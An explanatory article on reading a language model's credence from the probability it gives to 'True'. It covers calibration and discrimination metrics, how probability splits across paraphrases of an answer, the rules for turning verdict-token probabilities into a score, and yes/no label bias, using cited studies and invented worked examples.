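# Measuring a language model's credence by asking whether a statement is true

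## What is measured when a model is asked whether a statement is true?

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Researchers who want to know how confident a model is in a claim can show it the claim, ask whether it is true, and read the probability that the model gives to the reply "True". Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) named this number P(True) in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, where they studied whether a model can tell its own correct answers from its wrong ones. The method is still in regular use, and *Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026) lists it as the simplest of the techniques it compares.

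Asking a model whether a statement is true gives a probability for the next piece of text. It takes several steps to get from that probability to a degree of belief in the statement.

### Tokens, strings and propositions

A model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. For any sequence it computes a score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1, and each probability estimates how likely that token is to come next. If token *k* has logit $x_k$, its probability is

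$$p_k = \frac{e^{x_k/T}}{\sum_i e^{x_i/T}}$$

where *T*, the temperature, is a setting that the user chooses. At *T* = 1, the usual value in training, the distribution stays as the model learned it. Lower temperatures pile more of the probability onto the leading tokens and higher ones spread it out.

To write an answer, a program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. (If the program always takes the most probable token instead, the procedure is greedy decoding.) Suppose the text is "Who was the first president of the United States?" and the model gives 0.6 to "George". With "George" added, it gives 0.95 to "Washington". The probability of the whole answer is the product, 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57. This is the chain rule, and for an answer of *n* tokens after a prompt *s* it reads

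$$p(t_1,\dots,t_n \mid s) = p(t_1 \mid s)\; p(t_2 \mid s, t_1) \cdots p(t_n \mid s, t_1,\dots,t_{n-1})$$

Long strings have very low probabilities. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, give the example of fifty words, each with probability 0.8, whose joint probability is about 0.000014. So a correct paragraph can easily be less probable than a wrong one-word answer.

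What these probabilities estimate depends on the model's training. A base model has learned only to predict the next token in a very large body of text, so its probabilities estimate how human writing continues. Developers usually post-train a base model before releasing it as a chatbot, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which shifts the model towards replies that people rate highly. Kadavath and colleagues worked mainly with base models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters, and noted that reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's probability on whatever earned the most reward. A probability of 0.9 from a post-trained model may therefore mean something different from a 0.9 from its base model.

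All of this concerns strings, and a string is different from what it means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structured Propositions* (1997) gives the standard example: an English speaker who utters "Snow is white" and a German speaker who utters "Schnee ist weiss" have said the same thing, which philosophers call a proposition. Propositions are what is primarily true or false, and what people believe or doubt. A model's output gives probabilities only for strings, so "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" get separate probabilities even though they answer the question equally well.

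Belief comes in degrees. Someone can be certain that Vienna is the capital of Austria but only fairly sure that it has more inhabitants than Budapest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* uses this contrast to distinguish full from partial belief. A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a number from 0 to 1, so a person who is 80% confident of a claim has a credence of 0.8 in it. The encyclopedia's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes two ways to interpret this number. The first is based on betting, so that someone with a credence of 0.8 in a claim can acceptably pay up to $80 for a ticket that pays $100 if the claim is true. The second treats a credence as an estimate of the claim's truth value, where true is 1 and false is 0, so 0.8 is a better estimate than 0.6 if the claim is true.

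Two models can answer the same share of questions correctly while only one gives a confidence score that indicates which answers are doubtful. A program can use such a score to withhold a doubtful answer or pass it to a person, and a reader can use it to decide what to check. Kadavath and colleagues had the longer-term aim of training honest systems, which they took to require that a model evaluate its own confidence accurately. Keeling and Street point out that withholding or checking answers requires only a score that matches the facts often enough, whatever produces it. Training honest systems requires the score to reflect something in the model, and Keeling and Street hold that current evidence leaves open whether models have credences at all.

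### The truth query

Kadavath and colleagues' prompt gives a question, a proposed answer (such as "George Washington"), and two options, "(A) True" and "(B) False". It ends with "The proposed answer is:", so the natural continuation is one of the two labels. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to the label for "True". Some implementations divide this by the combined probability of both labels, which can change the result.

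In the simplest case, the model judges a statement that someone else has supplied. Kadavath and colleagues took multiple-choice questions from BIG Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, and kept the right option and one randomly chosen wrong option for each question. They put each option in a separate truth query, so exactly half of the proposed answers were correct. The probabilities from their largest model were close to the observed frequencies of correct answers.

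They were mainly interested, though, in having a model judge its own answers. They first asked the question in open-ended form and sampled an answer at *T* = 1, then put that answer in the "Proposed Answer" line of a fresh prompt and read off P(True). They did this for trivia, arithmetic, story completion, mathematical word problems and Python programming. For the last two, the proposed answer is a complete worked solution or program, and P(True) is a single probability for all of it.

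Computationally, the second step is the same as judging a stranger's statement. The prompt doesn't identify who wrote the statement, and Kadavath and colleagues note that models typically have no explicit way to distinguish their own text from other text. But a wrong option picked at random may be silly, whereas a model's own wrong answer was plausible enough for the model to generate. The share of correct answers is also no longer fixed at half, but equals the model's accuracy.

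Two papers that both report P(True) may have measured somewhat different things, because the prompt, the answer being judged and the scoring all vary. In one variant, Kadavath and colleagues listed five sampled answers as "brainstormed ideas" above the answer to be judged, so the model could see its own alternatives. They also compared prompts with and without worked examples. A later paper, *Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*, judges one greedy answer instead of a random sample. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) drops the lettered options and takes the negative logarithm of the probability of the word "True", so a high score means high uncertainty. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) asks for a full sentence stating that the answer is true or false, and uses the probability of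 the token "true" within that sentence as the score.

A truth query is easy to confuse with other ways of getting a confidence score. The most similar is generation probability, the probability that the model produces the answer when given only the question. One worked example in the 2022 prompt asks for the name of a celebrated civil rights leader. Many names are correct, and a truth query can give each of them a probability near 1, but their generation probabilities can add up to at most 1. Sampling a hundred answers and counting how often each comes up also estimates generation probability.

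Researchers can also ask the model to state its credence as a percentage. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* does this with a separate prompt that requests a number from 0 to 100. The model generates this percentage as text, and Keeling and Street object that chance determines which of several possible percentages it reports on a given run. P(True) avoids this particular problem because it takes the probability directly from the model's output distribution, without sampling a verdict.

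P(IK), short for "I know", comes from the same 2022 paper as P(True), but it is assigned to a question before any answer is proposed. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each training question, marked them right or wrong, and fine-tuned the model with an extra output that predicts how likely the model is to answer correctly. *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026), a study of code generation, instead uses "P(True)" for the share of sampled programs that pass a set of tests. That is close to what P(IK) is trained to predict, and it does not involve asking the model whether a statement is true.

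### Scoring the judgments

A single judgment of 0.7 cannot be right or wrong by itself, but many judgments together can be checked for two separate properties, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is whether the numbers match how often the statements are true, and discrimination is whether true statements get higher numbers than false ones. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) explains calibration with 100 predictions made at a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. Calibration is perfect when this match holds at every level of confidence.

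Here are ten statements with invented values of P(True), five of the statements true and five false.

| Statement | P(True) | In fact |
|---|---|---|
| Water consists of hydrogen and oxygen. | 0.95 | true |
| Canberra is the capital of Australia. | 0.85 | true |
| The Great Wall of China is visible to the naked eye from the Moon. | 0.75 | false |
| Venus spins in the opposite direction to the Earth. | 0.65 | true |
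| Nicaragua borders Honduras. | 0.55 | true |
| Istanbul is the capital of Turkey. | 0.45 | false |
| Reno, Nevada, lies west of Los Angeles. | 0.35 | true |
| The Nile flows into the Red Sea. | 0.25 | false |
| Spiders have six legs. | 0.15 | false |
| Paris is a city in Spain. | 0.05 | false |

No finite test can check every level of confidence, so the usual summary, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts the judgments into bins. For each bin it takes the gap between the average probability and the share of statements that are true, and then averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

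$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

With five bins of equal width, the ten statements fall into pairs. The top pair averages 0.90 and both statements are true, a gap of 0.10. The next averages 0.70 with one of two true, a gap of 0.20. The remaining gaps are 0, 0.20 and 0.10, so the ECE is 0.12.

The choice of bins affects ECE a good deal. The same judgments give an ECE of 0.05 with two bins split at 0.5, and 0.33 with ten bins of one statement each. Kadavath and colleagues used ten bins holding equal numbers of predictions, while Guo and colleagues used bins of equal width, so figures from different papers are not always comparable. Larger samples reduce the problem without removing it. *VOLTA* (2026), a paper on training methods for calibrated networks, mentions a cumulative measure that avoids choosing a bin width.

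The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between each probability $p_i$ and the truth value $c_i$, which is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(p_i - c_i)^2$$

A lower score is better. The score for the ten statements is 0.1625, and the statements about the Great Wall and Reno account for about 60% of that, because a confident mistake raises the score much more than a hesitant one.

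AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only discrimination. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half. Five true and five false statements make 25 true-false pairs. The model orders 21 of them correctly, so its AUROC is 0.84. Three of the four errors occur because the false statement about the Great Wall scores higher than the true ones about Venus, Nicaragua and Reno. The fourth occurs because the false statement about Istanbul scores higher than the true one about Reno.

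The measures can come apart completely, as a few other ways of scoring the same ten statements make plain (ECE with five equal bins).

| Scores | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten values above | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| The same values, each moved halfway to 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 for every statement | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.30 for every true statement, 0.20 for every false one | 0.45 | 0.27 | 1 |

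Moving every value halfway to 0.5 damages calibration but doesn't change the order. This kind of fault is easy to repair. Guo and colleagues found that on most of their datasets, fitting a single temperature brought a classifier's confidence surprisingly close to its accuracy. A constant 0.5 is perfectly calibrated here but can't distinguish true statements from false ones. The last row ranks the statements perfectly but has a worse Brier score than the constant.

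The constant 0.5 has a perfect ECE because half the statements are true. When a model judges its own answers, the split depends on how often it is right. A model that gets 30% of its answers right and returns 0.3 for every one is also perfectly calibrated. Its Brier score of 0.21 looks better than the 0.25 from always returning 0.5 on a balanced set, but its AUROC is still 0.5. Kadavath and colleagues encountered this problem on a programming test where their small models wrote hardly any working code, so a model could get a low Brier score by rejecting nearly everything.

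## Does judging one fixed statement avoid probability split across paraphrases?

When a model answers an open question, each possible wording of the answer has its own probability, and the probabilities of all complete replies add up to 1. Wordings that mean the same thing therefore take probability from each other. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this effect *surface form competition*. A surface form is the exact string that expresses an idea. As a result, a model can put most of its probability on one answer while each wording of that answer has a low probability.

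A truth query puts the answer in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to generate it and probability isn't split across its paraphrases. Wording can still affect the result in other ways.

### How paraphrases compete

Holtzman and colleagues use the question "What is the most populous nation in North America?" Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives "Canada" a probability of 0.40, "the United States" 0.25, "USA" 0.20 and "America" 0.15. The most probable string is "Canada", which is wrong. But the other three strings all name the United States, and their probabilities add up to 0.60, so the model is more likely than not to answer correctly.

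If a program samples its answers, the split does no harm, because 60% of the samples name the United States in some form. It does harm if a program picks the most probable string, or if a researcher takes 0.25 as the model's confidence that the answer is the United States. A common method for multiple-choice tests has the first problem, because it computes the probability of each option as a continuation of the question and picks the highest. Holtzman and colleagues report that GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, chose correctly between "USA" and "Canada" under this method, but preferred "Canada" when they replaced "USA" with the rarer "U.S. of A."

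### Correcting for rare wordings

Holtzman and colleagues' correction compares an option's probability after the question with its probability in that kind of text generally:

$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid x_{\text{domain}})}$$

Here *x* is the question, *y* is the option, and $x_{\text{domain}}$ is a short prompt without the question, such as "? the answer is:". Domain conditional pointwise mutual information, or PMI<sub>DC</sub>, is the logarithm of this ratio. A string like "U.S. of A." is improbable in almost any context, so it can score high even if its probability after the question is modest.

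The correction compensates for the rarity of a string, but it doesn't add up the probabilities of paraphrases. If "Canada" has a probability of 0.001 after the short prompt, its score in the example is 0.40/0.001 = 400. "The United States" can score higher only if its probability after the short prompt is below 0.000625. It would have to be a clearly rarer answer than "Canada", which seems unlikely.

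In tests on 16 multiple-choice sets with eight sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3 models, PMI<sub>DC</sub> had the best or joint best accuracy on 62.5% to 87% of the sets, depending on the model. For the largest GPT-3, it raised accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, from 33.2% to 58.0%. But it lowered accuracy from 73.5% to 63.3% on the easy part of ARC, a collection of school science tests. Holtzman and colleagues found that many correct answers in the easy part of ARC were stock phrases, so common strings were more likely to be correct, and the correction discarded this information.

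### Measuring the competition

A gain in accuracy doesn't show that competition was the cause of the earlier errors. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, therefore defined the competition as a quantity. For each answer choice $\ell$ in the list $L$, let $G_\ell$ be the set of all strings with the same meaning, including $\ell$ itself. The competition is the probability that falls on the unlisted synonyms:

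$$\mathrm{SFC} = \sum_{\ell \in L} \bigl( P(G_\ell \mid x) - P(\ell \mid x) \bigr)$$

If the choices are "Canada" and "the United States", the competition in the example is 0.60 − 0.25 = 0.35, the combined probability of "USA" and "America".

Nobody can list every synonym of an answer in practice, so Wiegreffe and colleagues put an upper limit on the total probability of the unlisted ones. They use the probability mass on answer choices (PMA), which is the sum of the probabilities of the listed strings. If no choice is the beginning of another, PMA is at most 1, and the unlisted synonyms can have at most the remaining 1 − PMA.

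The remainder can change the chosen answer only if it could lift another choice above the leader. If $\hat{y}$ is the most probable choice and $y_2$ the runner-up, competition cannot affect the result when

$$1 - \mathrm{PMA} < P(\hat{y} \mid x) - P(y_2 \mid x)$$

Wiegreffe and colleagues illustrate this with the question of what a person should use to submerge themselves in water. If "whirlpool bath" has probability 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, the remainder is 0.10. Even if all of that belonged to synonyms of "puddle", the total for "puddle" would reach only 0.45. In the North American example, the remainder of 0.35 exceeds the gap of 0.15, so the condition fails, and competition does change the answer.

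### Showing the options first

Kadavath and colleagues faced this problem in 2022 when testing models on multiple-choice questions. They wrote that the model must see the options before choosing. Otherwise they would not expect calibrated probabilities, because an option such as "Washington" shares its probability with paraphrases and more specific versions. They labeled the options with letters and used the letters' probabilities. Calibration was poorer in BIG Bench's default format, which also shows the options but requires the model to write out the chosen one in full.

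Wiegreffe and colleagues tested six models with prompts that contained only the question, also listed the options as text, or gave the options letters. With lettered options and one worked example, PMA was close to 100% for every model. The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 base model was given eight worked examples on a set of exam questions called MMLU. It met the condition above on under 5% of questions when the prompt contained only the question and on 98% when the options had letters, so competition could hardly have affected its choices in the lettered format.

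Higher probability mass on the answer choices (PMA) did not always come with higher accuracy. Two of the base models, GPT-3 curie and OPT 30B, were most accurate when prompted with the question alone, which gave the lowest PMA. On MMLU, the rank correlation between PMA and accuracy was −0.84 for both of these models and close to 1 for two instruction-tuned models, FLAN-T5 and text-davinci-003.

One reason is that PMA and accuracy depend on different parts of the prompt. When Wiegreffe and colleagues showed models the options without the question, average PMA on MMLU rose from 0 to 67%, but accuracy rose by only about 6 percentage points. Adding the question then raised PMA by about 3 points and accuracy by about 12. Listing the options makes them more probable, right or wrong, while the question does more to help the model pick the right one. Wiegreffe and colleagues also suggest that the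 bare question suits base models because it is closest to the next-token prediction they trained on.

It also matters where the extra probability goes. If showing the two options moves all the probability onto "Canada" and "the United States" in proportion to what each had before, they end up with about 0.62 and 0.38. PMA is then 1, but the answer is still wrong. The answer becomes right only if the probability of "USA" and "America" moves to "the United States".

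*Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) found a similar pattern when it scored each option by its most probable paraphrase. This raised the log-likelihoods of right and wrong options by nearly equal amounts; the difference was typically below 0.3. Wrong options gained slightly more in one setting, where accuracy fell by 1.9 points, and right options gained slightly more in another, where accuracy rose by 4.0 points. Even severe competition among paraphrases has little effect on which option scores highest if it affects all the options about equally.

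Wiegreffe and colleagues also found that PMI<sub>DC</sub> always helped when the prompt did not show the options, but usually reduced accuracy for the strongest models. They point out that the ratio penalises popular answers, since an answer that fits many questions has a high probability even when no question is given.

### Adding up the paraphrases

The natural measure of credence is the total probability of a meaning, which is 0.60 in the North American example. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, observe that one can sometimes sum over all paraphrases of a claim, but that a complex claim has far too many, and it is unclear which sentences count as paraphrases.

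Sampling avoids the need to list paraphrases. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled many answers to each question and had a strong language model reduce each one to a short standard answer, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same. They took the share of samples with the most common answer as the tested model's confidence. This confidence matched accuracy well for base models that replied with a word or a sentence. It was not reliably calibrated for instruction-tuned models, or for base models that reasoned step by step before answering.

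Someone has to decide which phrases to group together. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) gives a medical illustration in which "urgent review" has a probability of 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15. Rewording the prompt changes these to 0.20 and 0.40, so the most likely phrase changes while the total for urgent language stays at 0.60. Dixon fixes the groups in advance and records the probability that falls outside them. To estimate the probability that the patient's case is urgent, he adjusts the total with a correction fitted on other cases, which lowers it to 0.51 in the illustration.

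Grouping still leaves a model's probability divided among different correct answers, such as the names of different civil rights leaders.

### What changes in a truth query

Lettered options avoid competition between paraphrases, but the letters' probabilities still sum to 1, so each depends on the other options listed. Kadavath and colleagues wanted to know whether a model could judge each option by itself, so they first replaced the last option with "none of the above". Accuracy and calibration got worse, and even their largest model chose this option too rarely. They then turned to the truth query, which presents one proposed answer at a time.

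Each truth query is a separate prompt with its own probability distribution. The invented example might then look like this:

| Answer | Probability of generating it | P(True) when the prompt proposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| the United States | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| USA | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| America | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Sum | 1.00 | 2.80 |

The first column can't add up to more than 1. The second has no such limit, because each of its numbers competes only with other replies to the same prompt. For *n* paraphrases $s_1, \dots, s_n$ of a true claim,

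$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} P(s_i \mid \text{question}) \le 1, \qquad \text{while} \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n} P(\text{True} \mid \text{query about } s_i) \le n$$

A perfectly consistent model could give 0.9 to every paraphrase, and also to each of several different correct answers. The more specific versions that worried Kadavath and colleagues no longer take probability from "Washington", though they make additional claims, so a lower P(True) for them can be reasonable.

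Holtzman and colleagues ran an experiment similar to judging one fixed statement. They used COPA, a set of questions about causes and effects. One question begins "The bar closed because" and offers "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM". They turned the options into prompts, "It was crowded so" and "It was 3 AM so", and scored the same continuation, "the bar closed", after each. In the original order, "it was 3 AM" had a log-probability of about −16, and the equally good "it was 3:30AM" had about −20. In the reversed order, "the bar closed" had about −12 whether the prompt said 3 AM or 3:30AM.

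This example supports the argument for truth queries, but the accuracy figures are weaker evidence. Choosing by plain probability did better on the reversed questions for four of the eight models, equally well for one, and worse for three. The largest model was among those three, scoring 83.6% on the reversed questions and 85.2% on the originals. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that the original questions are phrased more naturally. Putting the answer in the prompt removes the competition between paraphrases but may reduce accuracy in other ways.

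Whether the probability is split across paraphrases depends on whether the statement is the model's input or its output. Some other methods score the statement as output, so they still use the probability of one particular wording. For example, *Truth in Contrast* (2026) compares a claim's likelihood after a factual heading with its likelihood after a non-factual one.

In a truth query, the probability of a positive verdict can still be split across forms of the reply, such as "True", "true" and "TRUE". This is a much smaller problem than the split across paraphrases, because a programmer can list the likely variants and add up their probabilities. *alkhder at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) does this with five forms of each verdict.

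Wiegreffe and colleagues count "True" and "False" as a set of answer choices, so their condition applies here too, but it guarantees only that paraphrases won't change the verdict. Suppose "True" has probability 0.55, "False" has 0.35, and other strings share the remaining 0.10. The verdict stays "True" because 0.10 is less than the 0.20 gap. The credence is less certain, since the total probability of all positive replies could be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.65. A credence estimate therefore requires the probability outside the listed verdicts to be small, not just smaller than the gap.

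Removing competition between paraphrases does not guarantee calibration either. Lin and colleagues tested a version of P(True) on GPT-3, which they called the indirect logit, and noted that it can handle questions with multiple correct answers. They fine-tuned the model to predict "True" or "False" after its own answers to addition and subtraction problems, then tested it on questions such as "Name any prime number below 208?" The model was strongly underconfident. Its Brier score was 0.337, about the same as the 0.341 from always giving the same confidence, while a version fine-tuned to write its confidence as a number scored 0.220.

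Paraphrases can't explain this failure, since the answers were whole numbers and the model judged them one at a time. GPT-3's median accuracy was only 21% on the training questions, compared with 65% on the test questions, and Lin and colleagues think the indirect logit probably overfitted to the training set. On other test questions with only one correct answer, the indirect logit was the best calibrated of the methods they compared.

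### The wording shown and the source of the statement

Truth queries that use "USA" and "the United States" are different inputs, so a model may return a different P(True) for each. This is a different problem from surface form competition, which lowers the probability of each paraphrase even in a model that treats them all as equivalent, because the paraphrases share a fixed total probability. A difference between two truth judgments of the same claim is an inconsistency in the model, which a better model might not have. Experiments are needed to measure how large such differences are.

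Some differences in P(True) are legitimate. "America" can also mean a pair of continents, so a somewhat lower P(True) for it in the table would make sense. Before calling a difference an error, someone must decide whether the two strings express the same proposition, as grouping also requires.

The other difficulty is that a truth query needs a statement to judge. Someone checking a claim already has one, but someone with only a question usually has to take candidates from the model's open answers, where paraphrases still compete for probability. If each answer in the example is a single token, greedy decoding proposes "Canada", and a P(True) of 0.20 would show that this answer is doubtful without providing a better one.

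Sampling reduces this problem, because the chance of sampling a meaning depends on its total probability across all wordings. In the example, five samples include at least one name for the United States 99% of the time (1 − 0.4<sup>5</sup>). But if the correct answer has a total probability of only 0.01, five samples include it about 5% of the time, and a truth query can't judge an answer that hasn't been proposed.

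When Kadavath and colleagues listed five sampled answers above the proposed one, the model's judgments improved on all their short-answer tasks, with smaller gains on long answers. The sampled answers are part of the prompt, so they can change the model's judgment of the proposed answer but don't take probability from it.

When a model is asked whether a statement is true, the statement no longer has to share a fixed total of probability with its paraphrases and with other correct answers. The verdict words still share a total, but this is manageable because there are few of them. The resulting P(True) is for one wording of the statement, so using it as a credence in the proposition assumes that other wordings would give about the same number.

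## How is "yes" or "no" turned into a probability, and what distorts it?

After a truth query, every token in the model's vocabulary has some probability of coming next, including "True", "False", "true" and "The". A credence is a single number, so it has to be computed from these probabilities by a rule, called a readout. Researchers use several readouts, which can give very different numbers for the same reply. A model may also favor one verdict word regardless of the statement, which affects all of the readouts.

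### Four readouts

The simplest readout is $p_T$, the probability the model assigns to the token "True". *Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.p_true*, from LM-Polygraph, an open-source library for estimating uncertainty, computes the negative logarithm of $p_T$. Its prompt offers the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", so a model that tends to reply with a letter may have a low $p_T$ even for an answer it accepts.

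*P(True)*, from the American health company CVS Health, documents how its UQLM library scores a reply. The score is $p_T$ if the model replies "True" and $1 - p_F$ if it replies "False".

Renormalization divides by the combined probability of the two verdict tokens, the tokens that carry the reply:

$$\frac{p_T}{p_T + p_F} = \sigma(z_T - z_F), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $z_T$ and $z_F$ are the logits of the two tokens, and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The result doesn't depend on the logits of the other tokens in the vocabulary.

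The last readout adds up the probabilities of each verdict's spellings, then renormalizes the totals. *RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026) combines "Yes" with and without a leading space in this way, because a model's vocabulary can contain both as separate tokens.

Suppose "True" has probability 0.30, "False" has 0.10, and all other tokens share the remaining 0.60.

| Readout | Calculation | Result |
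|---|---|---|
| Probability of "True" | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| One minus the probability of "False" | 1 − 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Renormalized | 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10) | 0.75 |
| Spellings added first, if "true" has 0.10 and "false" has 0.30 | 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.40) | 0.50 |

The first two results differ by the probability outside the two tokens, and the renormalized value always lies between them. All three agree when nearly all the probability is on "True" and "False". When it isn't, UQLM's rule can make the model appear more confident in a statement after rejecting it than after accepting it. If the program samples the verdict, a reply of "True" scores 0.30 and a reply of "False" scores 0.90.

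Renormalization avoids this but hides how much probability it leaves out. "True" at 0.003 and "False" at 0.001 also give 0.75, although the model is very unlikely to reply with either word. Anyone who reports a renormalized P(True) should therefore also report the combined probability of the verdict tokens.

The readout can also change which of two statements ranks higher. A second statement with 0.45 on each token scores above the first by raw probability (0.45 against 0.30) but below it after renormalization (0.50 against 0.75). *Truth in Contrast* tested both readouts on 48,680 short true and false statements in eight languages, using 12 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models with up to 14 billion parameters. Renormalization raised the average AUROC from 0.59 to 0.69 and lowered the ECE from 0.34 to 0.21. The raw probability also depended heavily on formatting. For base models, its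 ECE was 0.20 with plain text and 0.45 with a chat template, the markup that separates the user's turns from the model's.

### What a lean toward one verdict consists of

Label bias is a preference for one verdict token regardless of the statement. It is easiest to describe with log-odds, the logarithm of $p_T/p_F$, which equals $z_T - z_F$. Log-odds of 0 correspond to a renormalized probability of 0.5, and positive values favor "True". In a simple model, the log-odds are the sum of a part that depends on the statement and a constant, the label bias. A bias of −1 lowers a probability of 0.50 to 0.27 but lowers 0.98 only to 0.95. A test that uses only easy statements can therefore miss a bias that would distort the probability of every doubtful one.

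A model's lean toward one answer can have several causes. With the question "Is this statement true? Answer Yes or No", the lean could come from the word "Yes" itself, from its place first in the list, or from the fact that it accepts the claim. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) varied these features separately. The study gave ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families 20 moral dilemmas, each a choice between doing some harm for a greater good and following a moral rule. It covered 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting, with about 1.35 million separate requests.

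The basic comparison uses two questions, "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?". A model with a settled view should reply "yes" to one and "no" to the other. Let $p_+$ be the share of replies that favor the greater-good course when "yes" expresses that view, and $p_-$ the share when "no" expresses it. The gap $d = p_+ - p_-$ is 0 for a consistent model and can reach +1 for a model that always replies "yes" or −1 for one that always replies "no". Huang measured the gap with "yes" printed first and again with "no" printed first, and split the first gap into two parts:

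$$d_{\text{yes first}} = \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}\,(d_{\text{yes first}} - d_{\text{no first}})}_{\text{position}} + \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}\,(d_{\text{yes first}} + d_{\text{no first}})}_{\text{word}}$$

The word part still combines two things, since "yes" is both a word and an affirmative verdict. So Huang also replaced the words with the letters A and B and varied which letter stood for the affirmative verdict, which option came first, and whether the question asked about approving or opposing. Any remaining preference for the affirmative option belongs to the verdict itself, whatever label it carries. The results for three models, with reasoning off for Sonnet and Luna, show how different the mixtures can be:

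| Model | Gap with "yes" first | Position | Word | Pull toward the affirmative verdict (A/B labels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.21 | −0.70 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.33 | −0.40 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.08 | −0.05 | −0.03 | +0.42 |

The two Claude models were biased against the word "yes" and the option printed first, but showed no clear bias toward either verdict when letters replaced the words. Luna looks almost unbiased in the yes/no format, but with letters it was strongly biased toward the affirmative option, and this bias persisted when Huang used other pairs of labels. Luna may have a bias toward the affirmative verdict that cancels a bias against the word "yes", or the affirmative bias may appear only when the labels are neutral. Either way, changing the labels can introduce a net bias that the original format didn't have.

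The average gap can also be small because the test was poorly suited to detecting a larger one. GPT-5.4-mini, with reasoning off, was close to undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas in the main analysis and still had a word pull near zero, which is good evidence that it had little bias of this kind. Gemini 3 Flash was close to undecided on only three. In Huang's fitted model, its small average gap comes from a lean toward "no" and an opposing lean toward the first option.

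These figures measure moral approval, which differs from judging facts. A clear factual statement is either true or false, but a dilemma has no answer key, and a person can be neutral about a course of action. A model may also be undecided on many dilemmas but few well-known facts, so its factual judgments could show a much smaller lean. The experiment is useful for truth queries because it separates parts of the reply format that both kinds of question share, but its figures shouldn't be carried over to P(True).

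### The direction differs by model

Bhatt and Ivanova tested 12 open-weight models, half of them base and half instruction-tuned, on factual and reasoning questions. Their four yes/no sets cover arithmetic, reading comprehension, properties of things, and everyday situations. The correct answer is "yes" for half the questions in each set, but all the models leaned moderately toward "No". Llama 3.1 8B gave the same answer to about 91% of the reading questions and got 59.0% right. The instruction-tuned version gave its more common answer about 63% of the time and got 86.6% right.

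A larger comparison found that some models lean toward "yes" and others toward "no". Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, asked 29 models 14,320 questions, such as whether it is true that someone *might* be at a party, given that the person will *probably* be there. They subtracted each model's accuracy on questions whose answer was "no" from its accuracy on those whose answer was "yes", so a positive difference indicates a lean toward "yes". The difference was positive for 15 models and negative for 14. It ranged from +0.84 for Qwen3 0.6B, which nearly always replied "Yes", to −0.66 for the smallest Gemma 4 model. Even within the Qwen3 family, the 8B model leaned toward "Yes" (+0.28) and the 4B and 14B models toward "No" (−0.57 and −0.39).

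Overall accuracy hides much of this. Qwen3 0.6B got 54.8% of the questions right, but only about 10% of those with the answer "no". Hasan and colleagues also report the lower of a model's accuracies on "yes" and "no" questions, which is 0.5 for a model that guesses at random and 0 for one that always gives the same reply. Only 9 of the 29 models exceeded 0.5. About half the questions are negated, so this lower accuracy also depends on how well a model handles negation.

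People answering surveys tend to agree with a statement whatever its content, a habit called acquiescence bias. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five models for this bias with 3,394 English questions about legal texts. The neutral version offered two options, such as "Valid" and "Void". A second version asked whether the first option was right ("Is this clause valid?"), and a third asked "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" All five models replied "No" to the second version 31% to 203% more often than they had picked the second option in the neutral version. Four of the five also replied "No" to the third version more often than they had picked that option, and Braun concluded that models favor the word "no" whether it means agreement or disagreement. The results in German and Polish showed no clear pattern.

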